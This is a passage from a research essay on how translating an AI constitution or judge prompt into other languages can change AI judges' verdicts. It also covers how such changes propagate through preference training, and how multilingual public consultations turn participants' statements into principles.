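The Catalan prompt also wasn't an exact translation. In the published English template, the judge is "an evaluator" and has to score each criterion before giving an overall score. In the Catalan template, the judge is an expert and only has to give a score from 1 to 5 with a brief justification. A change in the verdict could come from any of these differences.

Aya Expanse's results are harder to attribute to faulty prompts. Its scores fell by 2.16 points in Yoruba, 1.56 in Hausa and 1.20 in Swahili, none of which the researchers list among the languages whose prompts they verified. But its scores also fell by 1.19 points in Persian, where they did verify the prompt.

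Translated prompts also lowered scores more for fluency (how natural a translation sounds) than for any other criterion. Scores for adequacy (whether it preserves everything in the source) differed by at most half a point between groups of languages. A judge can check adequacy line by line but has to rely more on impression for fluency. This is consistent with the contrast between refusal and cultural sensitivity, but it is weak evidence because the comparison prompt was flawed.

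A careful translation can leave scores almost unchanged. Chung and Freienthal had a native speaker translate their judge's instructions into Estonian and rescored dialogues written by six models. Average scores differed by less than 0.05 points from those given under the English instructions. The criteria included coherence as well as grammar, so the test covered more than surface features. However, individual scores may have changed more than the averages, and the experiment used only one judge, GPT-5-mini.

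### Wrong translations

A translated principle could change verdicts more than English rewordings do for several reasons. The translation may be wrong, or it may be correct but use a word with a wider or narrower everyday meaning. The judge may also associate different norms with the other language. The remedy depends on which of these applies.

Mistranslation can drastically change a text's meaning. In *Global AI Ethics*, Hagerty and Rubinov (2019) describe how Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man in 2017 after machine translation turned his Facebook post saying "good morning" into "attack them".

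Smaller translation mistakes are easier to miss. For *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right, then translated them into seven other languages with Google Translate. In one scenario, a hurricane leaves much of a country "without power", and the government puts people in emergency shelters under surveillance. The Chinese version translates "power" as 权力, which means authority, not electricity. Much of the country therefore has no authority in the Chinese version, which might make a strong government response seem more justified to a model.

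The Romanian version of the same scenario has a worse mistake. In the English version, the government argues that monitoring "deters criminal activity". The Romanian version uses *determină*, which looks like "deters" but means "causes" or "determines", so the government argues that its surveillance causes crime.

A common check is to translate the text back into English and compare it with the original. Samway and colleagues did this and found an average similarity in meaning of 0.95 for Chinese and 0.94 for Romanian, where 1 is a perfect match. But this check can miss the mistake with 权力, because the word can be translated back as "power". An average over long paragraphs also hides isolated failures. Russian averaged 0.92, but its worst scenario scored 0.14.

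One mistranslated word matters more in a principle than in a long scenario, because a principle is short and the judge applies it to thousands of comparisons. In "Choose the response that least invades privacy", only the last three words distinguish it from a different principle. But a principle is also short enough for several bilingual people to check properly.

### Correct translations with a different everyday meaning

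Bilingual checkers may approve a translation whose key word has different connotations from the original. Facebook's "like" button is *curtir* in Brazilian Portuguese, which Hagerty and Rubinov describe as closer to "enjoy". They cite research by the anthropologists Rodrigo Ochigame and James Holston on an Indigenous group in Mato Grosso do Sul that was trying to regain its land. The group posted videos of attacks by private militias and photographs of activists' funerals. Many people found the posts important but were reluctant to say they "enjoyed" them. Facebook's algorithm treated the lack of likes as a lack of interest and showed the posts to fewer people.

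Hagerty and Rubinov stress that *curtir* isn't a mistranslation. An AI judge could have the same problem if a principle asked which response users would "like" more. Given the Portuguese version, it might understand the principle correctly and still mark down an accurate account of a killing because nobody would enjoy reading it.

"Privacy" may be another such word. According to Hagerty and Rubinov, Americans usually learn to think of privacy as an individual's natural right, while people who grew up in China are more likely to connect it with the family. They add that attitudes in China are changing and warn against treating a culture as a fixed list of traits.

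The privacy principle could therefore work well for the neighbour who won't say where she works, since she is outside the family whether privacy belongs to the family or the individual. A request to see an adult sister's medical results would be a better test, because a judge that treats privacy as the family's might rate the request as less invasive than one that treats it as the sister's. A better choice of word in the translation could not fix this, but the principle could be reworded to specify whose privacy it protects.

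People who read only the translated principle would change their verdicts whether the cause was this one or a mistranslation, so comparing their verdicts with the judge's wouldn't be enough to tell the two causes apart. Bilingual people who compared the translation with the original would notice a mistranslation but might well approve *curtir*.

### Norms that a judge associates with a language

A model may also give different moral answers in different languages even when the question means the same thing. Samway and colleagues asked eleven models how far they supported the governments' restrictions, and scored the replies from 1 (strong rejection) to 5 (strong endorsement). Most models were more accepting in Chinese and Hindi than in English or Spanish. GPT-3.5 varied the most across languages, from 2.82 in Spanish to 4.60 in Hindi. The models' averages differed most in Zulu, from 1.74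 for Claude to 4.30 for Qwen 2.5 72B.

The researchers repeated the experiment in four languages with scenarios based on the European Convention on Human Rights. The average score was 2.85 in English, 3.00 in Romanian, 3.07 in Russian and 3.39 in Chinese. All eleven models, which came from American, French and Chinese developers, scored higher in Chinese than in English.

The models may have learned different attitudes from text in different languages. But all eleven read the same translated scenarios, and a bad translation could have pushed them all in the same direction. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence about norms than it looks. The hurricane scenario does contain translation mistakes, though nobody has measured how much such mistakes affected the scores.

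Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) reduce this problem with a survey-based experiment in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*. They asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 actions are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), using the wording of two long-running international surveys in the languages in which people had answered them. They asked each question ten times per language and compared the model's average answers with those of the people surveyed.

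The model's answers differed substantially between languages, but languages that produced similar answers didn't clearly belong to the same language families. Its answers were closest to the views of people in English-speaking and Western European countries. Asking a question in a particular language therefore doesn't reliably produce answers that reflect its speakers' values, and translating a constitution probably wouldn't adapt it to local values.

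The model's answers were much more stable on some topics than on others. It condemned bribery, cheating on taxes, fare dodging and false benefit claims almost equally in every country's languages. Its answers on political violence varied more between countries than people's did, although people nearly everywhere reject it. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depended on its interpretation of the term, including the severity of the violence. If so, the variation may come from the meaning of the phrase as much as from moral norms.

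A principle against helping with bribery might therefore produce more consistent labels than one about political violence. But only one survey question covered political violence, and the experiment tested only one model, which is fairly old.

Different judges often don't move in the same direction when the language changes, as they probably would if norms attached to the language were the main cause. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested whether the users' requests were safe. The safety classifier Llama Guard 4 rated 64.2 percent of the advice requests safe in English but only 30.4 percent in Hindi, while Gemini's rate rose from 45.5 percent in English to 58.5 percent in Hindi. As with the asylum policy in Farsi, such results probably have more to do with how a particular model handles a language than with ideas of safety attached to the language.

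### A model's own opinion and a stated principle

The experiments on human rights and survey questions measured models' own moral answers. A judge working from a constitution has a different task, because the principle specifies what to value. A model might rate surveillance in a shelter as more acceptable when the question is in Chinese, and still correctly identify which of two responses invades privacy less.

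Samway and colleagues found some evidence that written instructions can outweigh the effect of language. They told the models to act as staunch defenders of either individual rights or government authority. Switching between these instructions changed the average score in English by 3.10 points, on a scale where the largest possible change is 4. The gap between English and Chinese in the European scenarios was 0.54 points, less than a fifth as large. The comparison is rough because the scenarios were different and the instructions were deliberately extreme.

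However, the instructions had a larger average effect in English than in Romanian or Chinese, the other two languages tested. Claude Sonnet 4 was an exception and was hardest to influence in English. The researchers suspect that its safety training works less well in other languages. A judge could therefore have the same opinions in English and Chinese but give different verdicts because it follows the constitution more closely in one of them. Testing the judge with a reversed principle in each language would reveal this.

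The same study also had a model apply a fixed standard to replies in different languages. The standard was a five-point rubric running from strong rejection to strong endorsement. In the main experiment, GPT-4.1 scored the replies after the researchers had translated them into English. To check whether translation biased the scores, they had Gemma 3 27B use the same rubric to score replies both in their original language and in English translation.

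The two sets of scores had similar distributions for most languages and models. The exception was Zulu, where Gemma's scores moved towards endorsement and towards the ends of the scale when it read the replies in English. Samway and colleagues think that translation from Zulu may have lost some detail. Gemma may also have misread the original Zulu, in which case its English scores would be the better ones.

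This check suggests that applying a stated standard is more stable than giving a moral opinion, but verdicts on individual replies can differ even when the distributions are similar. Another reason for caution is that the rubric's question is descriptive. Judging whether a reply supports the restriction is closer to spotting a refusal than to deciding whether something is safe.

The less specific a principle is, the more the judge has to rely on its own opinions. An instruction to do what is best for humanity, like the one Kundu and colleagues tested, gives the judge very little guidance on whether a government should restrict movement after a hurricane. The principle "Choose the response that better protects freedom of movement" settles most of that question. Researchers could test this with the human rights scenarios by asking a judge, in English and in Chinese, to choose between a reply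 that supports the restriction and one that opposes it. The judge would choose with no principle, with the broad principle and with the specific one. If the judge's opinions are the main source of the difference between its English and Chinese verdicts, that difference should shrink most under the specific principle.

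## How language-dependent labels affect the trained model

Suppose translating the privacy principle into Spanish changes 12 percent of a judge's verdicts. The effect on the trained model depends on whether those changes are random or mostly favour one kind of response.

### Random flips

Take many similar pairs in which response B fits the principle better, and let p be the probability that the judge prefers B. Now flip a random share e of the labels, whichever response they favour. A label for B can arise in two ways. Either the judge preferred B and the label stayed, which has probability p(1 − e), or the judge preferred A and the label flipped, which has probability (1 − p)e. Adding the two gives:

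observed share for B = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.12, the observed share is 0.12 + 0.76 × 0.80 = 0.728. A preference model learns a gap between the two scores equal to the log-odds of this share, ln(share / (1 − share)), so the gap falls from 1.39 to 0.98. B still scores higher, as it would for any e below 0.5.

The final stage of training, reinforcement learning, changes the model less when the gap is smaller. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original model. In the standard formula, training ideally multiplies the odds of the model writing B rather than A by e^(gap/β), where this e is the mathematical constant and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, a gap of 1.39 multiplies the odds by 4, and a gap of 0.98 by about 2.7.

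A developer could lower β to compensate, but random flips don't shrink every gap by the same proportion. The gap shrinks by 24 percent when the judge prefers B 55 percent of the time, but by 58 percent when it prefers B 99 percent of the time, because even a unanimous preference now produces matching labels only 88 percent of the time. The gap would therefore shrink most for the clearest invasions of privacy. But the flips probably cluster on close calls, as Ayyagari found when rerunning identical prompts. If so, the clear cases would keep most of their gap.

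More data helps with random flips. If e is the flip rate and two responses are closely matched, a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² = 1.7 times as many labels to identify the better one with the same confidence as without flips. A developer who knows e can also recover the original probability as (observed share − e) / (1 − 2e).

However, e can be about half the flip rate between English and Spanish. If both versions express the same standard and the judge makes independent random errors under each, an error rate of 6.4 percent in each language is enough for the verdicts to differ 12 percent of the time.

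### Shifts in one direction

Now suppose the Spanish wording makes the judge overlook some invasions of privacy. Of the labels that would have favoured B, 12 percent go to A instead, and none move the other way, so B's share falls from p to 0.88p.

| Labels for B before any flips | Learned gap | After random flips | After one-directional flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
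| 99% | 4.60 | 1.92 | 1.91 |

The two kinds of error have similar effects on clear cases, but only the one-directional error reverses the close case. In the first row, B's share falls from 55 to 48.4 percent, so the preference model learns to favour the more invasive response. The same happens to every pair where B's original share was between 50 and about 57 percent.

Collecting more labels makes this worse. With 100 labels on pairs like the one in the first row, the observed share has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the preference model might learn either ranking. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to half a point, and the model will almost certainly learn the wrong ranking.

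Real judges show both patterns. With the Farsi version of Mozilla.ai's asylum policy, GPT-5-nano judged Mistral Small's English answers more leniently. Its verdicts on Gemini's answers also changed, but those changes roughly cancelled out.

Reinforcement learning could enlarge a one-directional error, because the model keeps searching for responses that score well and may find ones whose faults the judge misses. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026), in *CroCo*, saw a possible sign of this in Danish. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses without first fitting a preference model to them. A separate reward model, trained on English preferences, scored the responses used in the pairs.

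When Zhang and colleagues built all the pairs in advance, results on Danish tasks rose by about 0.6 points. When the reward model kept scoring new answers during training, results stayed within 0.2 points of the starting level and varied more. They blame the second method's weaker results on a feedback loop that amplifies the reward model's biases. But they compared the two methods in only one language, and the second used 16 responses per prompt instead of 64, so the comparison is only suggestive.

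### Pairing principles with conversations

A preference model's input includes the conversation but not the principle. If the AI judge always applies the Spanish principle to Spanish conversations, the conversation's language shows which version produced the label, and the preference model can learn a separate standard for each language. If the software picks the principle's language at random, the conversation's language doesn't show which version was used, so the preference model learns an average of the versions' standards.

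Suppose that, for the same pair of responses, the label for B averages 0.80 under the English principle and 0.40 under the Spanish one, whichever language the conversation is in. The learned gaps would be:

| Language of the principle | Gap in English conversations | Gap in Spanish conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Always English | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Same as the conversation | 1.39 | −0.41 |
| Random, half of each | 0.41 | 0.41 |

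If the constitution's language matched the user's, training would reward the response that protects privacy in English and the one that invades it in Spanish. If the constitution's language were chosen at random, English and Spanish users would get the same standard, but a weaker one.

The random draw turns the difference between languages into noise, but it doesn't remove an error that many translations share. If nine out of ten translations of the principle are too lenient, the average will be too lenient, and this will now affect English-speaking users too.

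These effects are inferred, and a search found no study comparing a model trained on matched principles with one trained on randomly drawn ones. The separation in the second row might also be less complete in practice, because what a multilingual model learns in one language partly carries over to others. English labels could therefore shift the Spanish standard towards the English one.

Some evidence suggests that preference training is sensitive to how the languages of prompts and responses are paired. Zhang and colleagues' multilingual data included pairs of responses in different languages, so they could vary the language of the prompt. When the prompt was in the same language as the preferred response, results improved or stayed level in every language except Italian. When the prompt's language was random or matched the rejected response, results fell in most languages, by as much as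 4.7 points in French.

Some developers use this sensitivity deliberately. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) describes CLO, a method that trains a model to answer in the user's language by labelling a response in that language as preferred and an English one as rejected. A judge that favours English answers would accidentally produce the opposite labels. But both examples concern the language of a response, which a model may pick up more easily than a subtle difference in how a judge applies a principle.

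Testing the reasoning directly would require three preference models, one for each row of the table, and a set of identical conversations in both languages. A fourth model would help rule out ordinary rewording as the cause. It would use one English wording of the principle for English conversations and another English wording for Spanish ones.

### Constitutional AI in eight languages

Bevan (2024), in *Multilingual Constitutional AI*, used the matched arrangement, but with translated requests to rewrite answers instead of translated principles for a judge. Bevan started with about 7,000 prompts in Arabic, English, Filipino, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish, all meant to provoke harmful answers. The prompts came from *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, in which Aakanksha and colleagues (2024) had labelled each one with the harms it involves.

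Bevan inserted the harm labels into the 16 critique requests and 16 revision requests from Anthropic's original constitution, so that each request named the harm to look for or remove. Bevan then used a translation model, NLLB-3.3B, to put the requests into the language of the prompt.

A version of the model Mistral Nemo that could no longer refuse requests wrote a first answer and then revised it. Each training pair labeled the revised answer as preferred and the first as rejected. Bevan trained the 12-billion-parameter base version of Mistral Nemo on example answers and then on pairs, with safety data making up 15 percent of each set. GPT-4o judged the resulting models' answers to 600 new prompts.

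| Model | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Same general training, no safety data | 31% |
| Mistral's own safety-trained version | 25% |
| Critique, then revision | 25% |
| Revision only | 14% |

The fall from 31 to 14 percent is far too large to be chance. But the model at 31 percent had no safety data in any language, so the fall combines the effect of adding safety data with any effect of translating the requests, and it doesn't show that translation helped.

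Bevan suggests an English-only version as future work and warns that many local harms don't translate properly. A control could avoid this problem by keeping the prompts in their original languages and giving only the critique and revision requests in English. If harmful answers still fell to 14 percent, that would mean translating the requests had made little difference.

The experiment also can't show what happens when a translated principle changes a verdict, because no judge chose between the answers. The revised answer was automatically labeled as better, even if a mistranslated request had failed to remove the harmful content. The model learns little about harm from a pair in which both answers are harmful, and may even learn to write the harmful content.

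Adding a critique, which requires a second translated instruction, made the results worse. Translation probably isn't the main cause, because Bevan noticed more stray phrases, such as "Sure, here's the revised response", in the data made with critiques, both in English and in other languages. Bai and colleagues had found that critiques helped small models.

Harms specific to one language or culture fell more than harms that apply everywhere. In Filipino, the revision-only model gave fewer harmful answers than the model without safety data, but the other two gave more. The results for single languages are uncertain. If the 600 prompts were evenly divided, each language had 75, and a rate based on 75 prompts can easily be off by ten percentage points. Bevan didn't measure helpfulness, so the best model may have become safer partly by giving less useful answers.

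### The charter behind Apertus

Apertus, the open Swiss language model, was trained on verdicts from a judge that applied an English charter. Its 2025 technical report, *Apertus*, prints both the charter and the judge's prompt in English. The judge, Qwen3-32B, receives the whole charter, which is slightly more than two pages long, with instructions to rate a response from 1 to 9 without explaining its choice. The final score is an average of the nine possible scores, each weighted by the probability the judge assigns to it.

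The judge scored responses to 72,698 prompts on controversial subjects, about 16 percent of the prompts at this stage of training. A general reward model handled the other 380,537. The controversial prompts came from a general preference dataset, a multilingual collection called PolygloToxicityPrompts, and PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested issues. The report's description of the data gives no breakdown by language, so it doesn't show how often the judge applied the English charter to conversations in German or Hindi.

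Language could also affect whether the charter applied. Qwen3-32B classified prompts from the general dataset as controversial or not, using English instructions that required it to reason in English. Its labels matched human labels 73 percent of the time, and pairs of people agreed 66 percent of the time. If it missed more controversial prompts in one language than in another, the charter would have applied to fewer responses in that language.

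Qwen3-32B is also one of the judges that gave much higher scores to weak responses in Hindi than in English when Zhou, Resck and colleagues tested it. A fixed bonus of that kind would have had little effect on Apertus, because its training method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), uses ranks instead of raw scores. For each prompt, the model being trained writes ten reference responses. A response's reward is the share of these ten that score no higher than it.

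Suppose a response scores 6 and seven of the ten references score 6 or less, so its reward is 0.7. If the judge adds a point to every score in Hindi, the response scores 7, the same seven references score 7 or less, and the reward is still 0.7. But if the judge misreads the Hindi response and two of the seven score above it, the reward falls to 0.5. The added point can also change the reward if some of the responses to a Hindi prompt are in English, because only the Hindi ones receive it.

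The Apertus researchers tested the judge by having Qwen3-32B make good responses progressively worse, with changes such as false facts, bad grammar and missing information, and checking whether the scores fell accordingly. This reasonably tests whether the judge notices poor quality, but not whether it applies the charter's article on autonomy and personal boundaries the same way to French and German responses.

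The English charter also influenced Apertus in other ways. An earlier stage of training included 226 questions and answers based on the charter, and some of the candidate responses came from models playing a persona drawn from it. The recommended system prompt, which gives a deployed chatbot its standing instructions, contains an English summary of the charter. Translating the charter could therefore change Apertus's behaviour even if every verdict stayed the same.

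The researchers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the eleven articles. Among people who expressed a view, agreement that chatbots should follow an article averaged 97.3 percent and was lowest, at 92.6 percent, for the article on professional advice. The researchers print the questions in English but don't state which language the respondents read. The respondents didn't judge any responses, so the survey shows support for the articles as written, not for the judge's interpretation of them.

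Apertus 1.5 came out in July 2026, and Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) notes that the charter is now called the Apertus Charter. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model has a separate stage of charter training, but the 70-billion-parameter model does not. That stage uses self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs. It may not involve labels that can flip, so the derivation above may not apply to it.

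*Democratizing the Foundation for Global Sovereign AI* (Schlag, 2026) describes the Apertus approach as using a variety of open-weight models as judges. Using several judges could reduce one-directional errors if they lean in different directions, as Gemma 3 and Aya Expanse did in Mehrabi and colleagues' study. It wouldn't help with a mistranslation in the charter that misleads all of them.

Researchers could study this with Apertus 1.5, since Xu and colleagues have released the scored responses and preference pairs from another stage of its training. A judge could score the same responses under English and German versions of the charter, and the researchers could then train a small model on each set of scores.

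### English-only and multilingual feedback

Several experiments compare training on English feedback with training on feedback in other languages, though none varies the language of a constitution. *CroCo* makes the clearest comparison. Zhang and colleagues machine-translated 20,000 prompts, had EuroLLM-9B write 64 responses to each in the target language, and used the English-trained reward model to choose the pairs. The table shows how DPO on English pairs and on target-language pairs changed EuroLLM-9B's results in each language.

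| Tested language | English pairs | Target-language pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Danish | +1.8 | +1.0 |
| German | +0.9 | +1.0 |
| Spanish | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| French | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Italian | −0.7 | +3.6 |
| Dutch | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Target-language pairs did better than English pairs in four of the six languages. (The paper's text lists Danish instead of Dutch among the four, which contradicts its own figures.) But the average advantage of target-language pairs depends on Italian. Across all six languages, the average gain is about 0.9 points with target-language pairs and 0.4 with English pairs. Without Italian, the averages are 0.3 and 0.6.

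The Italian gain also disappeared when Zhang and colleagues trained one model on all the languages together. The Italian score went from a gain of 3.6 points to a loss of 1.3, while the Spanish score went from a loss of 1.3 to a gain of 0.9. The tests measure skills such as reading comprehension and general knowledge, so they don't show whether the model applies the same values in each language.

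The experiment suggests that translation does more harm when a model learns to copy text than when it learns to choose between responses. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers, lowered results on average by 1.8 points with English examples and 3.6 points with translated ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that translation noise affects both responses in a pair, so the difference between them remains informative. If that's right, a poorly translated constitution could do more damage through rewritten example answers, like those in Bevan's first stage of training, than through feedback labels.

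The training language would still matter even if the labels were perfectly consistent. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained nine base models on reasoning problems with a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same problem. Software can check the answers, so the feedback doesn't depend on how an AI judge interprets a principle. Training in the tested language usually worked best, and English was often not the best substitute. For two of the models, training in Bengali improved results in Chinese more than training in any other language except Chinese.

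A developer who finds that multilingual feedback works better than English feedback can't conclude that the multilingual labels were more accurate, because the benefit may come from practice in the language. The same caution applies to Bevan's report that Dang and colleagues (2024) found preference training with multilingual data improved multilingual performance significantly more than English-only training.

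Some newer methods are designed to make training less sensitive to bad labels. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes one called MPO, by Zhao and colleagues (2025). MPO uses the gap in reward between safe and unsafe responses across languages, and doesn't need new preference pairs in each language. It did better than standard preference training on multilingual safety tests with noisy data.

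*CAPO* (2025) warns that translated preference data can carry over biases from the source language, and it weights each pair according to the difference in reward between the two responses. This should help with random flips on close calls, where the difference is small. It would help much less when a mistranslated principle makes the judge confidently prefer the wrong response.

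## Public consultations held in many languages

Developers can take a constitution's principles from the public instead of writing them themselves. If the participants speak several languages, they vote on translations of one another's statements, so translation begins before an AI judge reads the principles. The organisers then merge and reword the popular statements, and the final principle may be a sentence that no participant wrote in any language.

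In an invented consultation about how a chatbot should behave, a participant in Mexico writes, "La IA no debería ayudar a nadie a meterse en la vida de los demás", meaning that AI shouldn't help anyone pry into other people's lives. The statement applies to the earlier example of the neighbour who won't say where she works. It has to get through voting, merging and rewording before it can affect any labels.

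### How statements became principles in one country

The best-documented consultation took place in one country and needed no translation. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography, but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's statements and add their own. Starting from the researchers' 21 examples, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

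Moderators removed statements that were duplicates, offensive, irrelevant or too badly phrased to understand, which left 275. Polis then sorted the voters into two groups by how they voted. The researchers ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus", the product of the estimated shares of each group that agree. If 90 percent of one group and 85 percent of the other agree, the score is 0.90 × 0.85 = 0.765. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution at the time. This put the cut-off at 0.723.

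Three people independently merged similar statements and settled their disagreements by consensus. The researchers then reworded the merged statements for the judge, changing as little as possible. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

Huang and colleagues trained one model on these principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well on language and maths. But no test directly measured whether either model followed its principles, so even in English the experiment doesn't show how well the trained model reflects what the participants meant.

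### Voting on a translation

English speakers can't vote on the Mexican statement until a person or program translates it. "Meterse en" can mean "pry into" or "get involved in". Suppose the English version reads, "AI should not help anyone get involved in other people's lives." Someone who cares about privacy might vote against that because it seems to stop a chatbot from explaining how to support a lonely friend.

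A small loss of agreement can exclude a statement. Suppose 85 percent of a Spanish-speaking group agree with the original, and 90 percent of an English-speaking group would agree with a good translation. The score is 0.765, and the statement qualifies. If a poor translation lowers English speakers' agreement to 85 percent, the score falls to 0.7225, just below the American cut-off.

Group-aware consensus also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows. If all groups agree equally, a statement needs about 85 percent support in each of two groups to reach 0.723, but about 95.5 percent in each of seven. An organiser who treated each language as a group would have to lower the cut-off, or one mediocre translation could exclude a popular statement.

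Ranking statements by their lowest agreement in any group avoids this multiplication. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) used this measure and a second one in dialogues between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. But under this measure a statement's rank depends entirely on the group that agrees with it least, which may simply be the group that read the worst translation.

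Bad translations could even create apparent differences of opinion. Polis groups people by how they vote, not by language. If several statements read oddly in Spanish and Spanish speakers vote differently on them as a result, the software may put those voters in a separate group. Analysts would then see a political or cultural divide that the translation had partly caused.

Few statements would get enough votes to reveal this. The American consultation collected 38,252 votes on 275 statements, or at most about 139 per statement. Split equally among seven languages, that would be 20 votes per language. If 85 percent of 20 people agree, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points, too large to detect the five-point drop that excluded the Mexican statement.

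Some platforms, including the one Konya and colleagues used, Remesh, show each participant only some of the statements and estimate the missing votes. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) explains that Remesh combines a language model with a statistical model of voting patterns to estimate how far every segment of participants agrees with every response. If the language model works from the English translation, its estimate for Spanish speakers may describe their likely reaction to English wording they would never have seen.

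Moderators face a similar difficulty. According to *Multi-Language Conversations*, Remesh's guide for organisers, participants read and vote on answers in their chosen language, while moderators see every answer in one primary language. A moderator who applied Huang and colleagues' rules to the English translation might delete the Mexican statement as too badly phrased to understand, even though the Spanish was clear. Remesh includes the original answers in its data export, so an organiser can check them before deleting anything. The platform's profanity filter works only in English, so profanity in other languages can also get through.

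### Which statements count as duplicates

Suppose the Mexican statement gets a good translation and passes the vote. Another popular statement, written in English, reads, "AI should protect people's privacy." Someone now has to decide whether the two statements express the same idea.

If the statements are merged, the principle might become "Choose the response that best protects people's privacy". This leaves out the Mexican participant's specific objection to *helping* people pry. In the neighbour example, response A discloses nothing about the neighbour and only explains how to find out where she works, so a judge could apply the Mexican statement more easily than the merged one.

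Keeping both statements can also overweight the idea they share, because software that draws principles at random will use that idea in about twice as many comparisons. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates partly for this reason, since participants who repeat an idea may not have seen the earlier version.

Large consultations may need software to merge similar principles. In *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1 split people's descriptions of how AI should behave into separate candidate principles. Another model turned each candidate into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar sentences close together. Software then grouped neighbouring candidates, and GPT-4.1 summarised the five nearest the centre of each group. In a survey, people preferred the resulting constitution to one inferred from preference labels alone.

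This method could go wrong in two ways when statements are in several languages. If the organisers translate everything into English first, "meterse en la vida de los demás" and "invadir la privacidad" might both become "invade privacy", and the software could not detect the difference. If they embed the original sentences instead, the model may place a Spanish statement too far from an English one with the same meaning, so both are kept as separate principles.

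The summary also favours the most common wording. In a group of 40 English statements and four Spanish ones, the centre probably lies near the English wording, and the five statements chosen for the summary may all be English. Bell and colleagues try to protect smaller viewpoints by allowing groups as small as three contributions. But if three people raise the same idea in three languages and the embeddings place them far apart, the idea may not get its own group.

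### Rewording a statement as a principle

A principle has to tell the judge how to choose between two responses, and few participants write that way. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) automated the rewording needed. They collected 495 items from earlier constitutions, public contributions and psychological theories, and narrowed them to 185. They prompted a language model to rewrite each item as "The assistant should ...", and used a second prompt to turn the result into "Choose the response that ...".

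The researchers checked all 185 principles by hand and found that 88.5 percent needed no changes, leaving about 21 that did. One of them read "Choose the response that seems like a friend", which they corrected to "Choose the response that makes the assistant seem like a friend". The faulty version is grammatical, so a translator who saw only that sentence would probably reproduce the mistake.

Even an example that Kyrychenko and colleagues use to illustrate the normal process changes the meaning slightly. It turns "The AI should always avoid sharing personal user data" into "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". The original covers only users' data, while the new version covers everybody's, including that of people who have never used the chatbot. Many people might prefer the broader rule, but it differs from the original item.

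Rewording can also turn a request for good behaviour into a ban on bad behaviour, or the reverse. Kyrychenko and colleagues had Llama-3-8B choose between responses from 1,800 conversations under each principle. Its choices matched people's preferences more closely when the principle was positive, such as "most reliable", than when it was negative, such as "least unreliable". After training, however, the models followed negative principles better than positive ones. A translator who replaces one form with the other to make the Spanish sound natural could therefore affect the labels without making an obvious mistake.

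All of this took place in English. Konya and colleagues had to choose a language for a similar step, in which a language model combined participants' statements into a few polished ones. They tried different mixtures of English and translated instructions, and asked native speakers of Hebrew and Palestinian Arabic to compare the results without knowing how the model had produced them. The reviewers always preferred the statements written with instructions and examples in their own language.

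These small, informal tests concerned writing rather than judging. In the experiments described earlier, AI judges were often at least as accurate with English rubrics as with translated ones. So the best language for drafting a principle may not be the best one for applying it.

If the developer later translates the finished principle for a Spanish-language judge, the Mexican participant's idea becomes "Elige la respuesta que mejor proteja la privacidad de las personas". This translation loses the participant's own wording, including the verb "meterse". A translator who saw the original statement could restore it.

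### A second vote on the final wording

Participants can catch some of these changes by voting again on the finished text. More than 100 peacebuilders took part in Konya and colleagues' dialogues between April and July 2024, first in separate groups for Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and then all together. After native speakers compared the three language versions of each joint statement, every participant voted on every statement, so none of the votes had to be estimated. Each statement had the support of at least 84 percent of every group.

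A second vote reveals wording that a group rejects. It can't reveal wording that two groups accept because they understand it differently.

Conversation may be better at finding that problem. The Israeli Jewish participants had listed "the justification for the attack on October 7" among the things they would not accept from the other side. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators discussed the list, some worried that this would also forbid explaining why the attack happened. They agreed that "justification" meant claiming the attack was morally right, and that explaining its causes was acceptable. An AI judge given only the original phrase could have applied either meaning, and might have applied different ones in Hebrew and Arabic.

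### How multilingual consultations have handled language

Organisers have generally taken more care over the questions they ask than over the answers they receive.

| Consultation | Languages | How organisers handled language | Use of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI | English | No translation | Principles for training a model |
| Israeli-Palestinian dialogues, joint stage | Hebrew, Palestinian Arabic, English | Machine translation of questions and final statements, corrected by native speakers; machine translation alone for live answers | Joint demands and public messages |
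| Global Dialogues | Seven | Machine translation of questions, with human adaptation; machine translation of answers | Mainly research and evaluations of AI models |
| Conference on the Future of Europe | 24 | Official information written in each language by hand; machine translation of contributions | Debate about EU policy |
| Anthropic's interviews | 70 | Claude interviewed people and classified their answers | Research that informs Claude's development |

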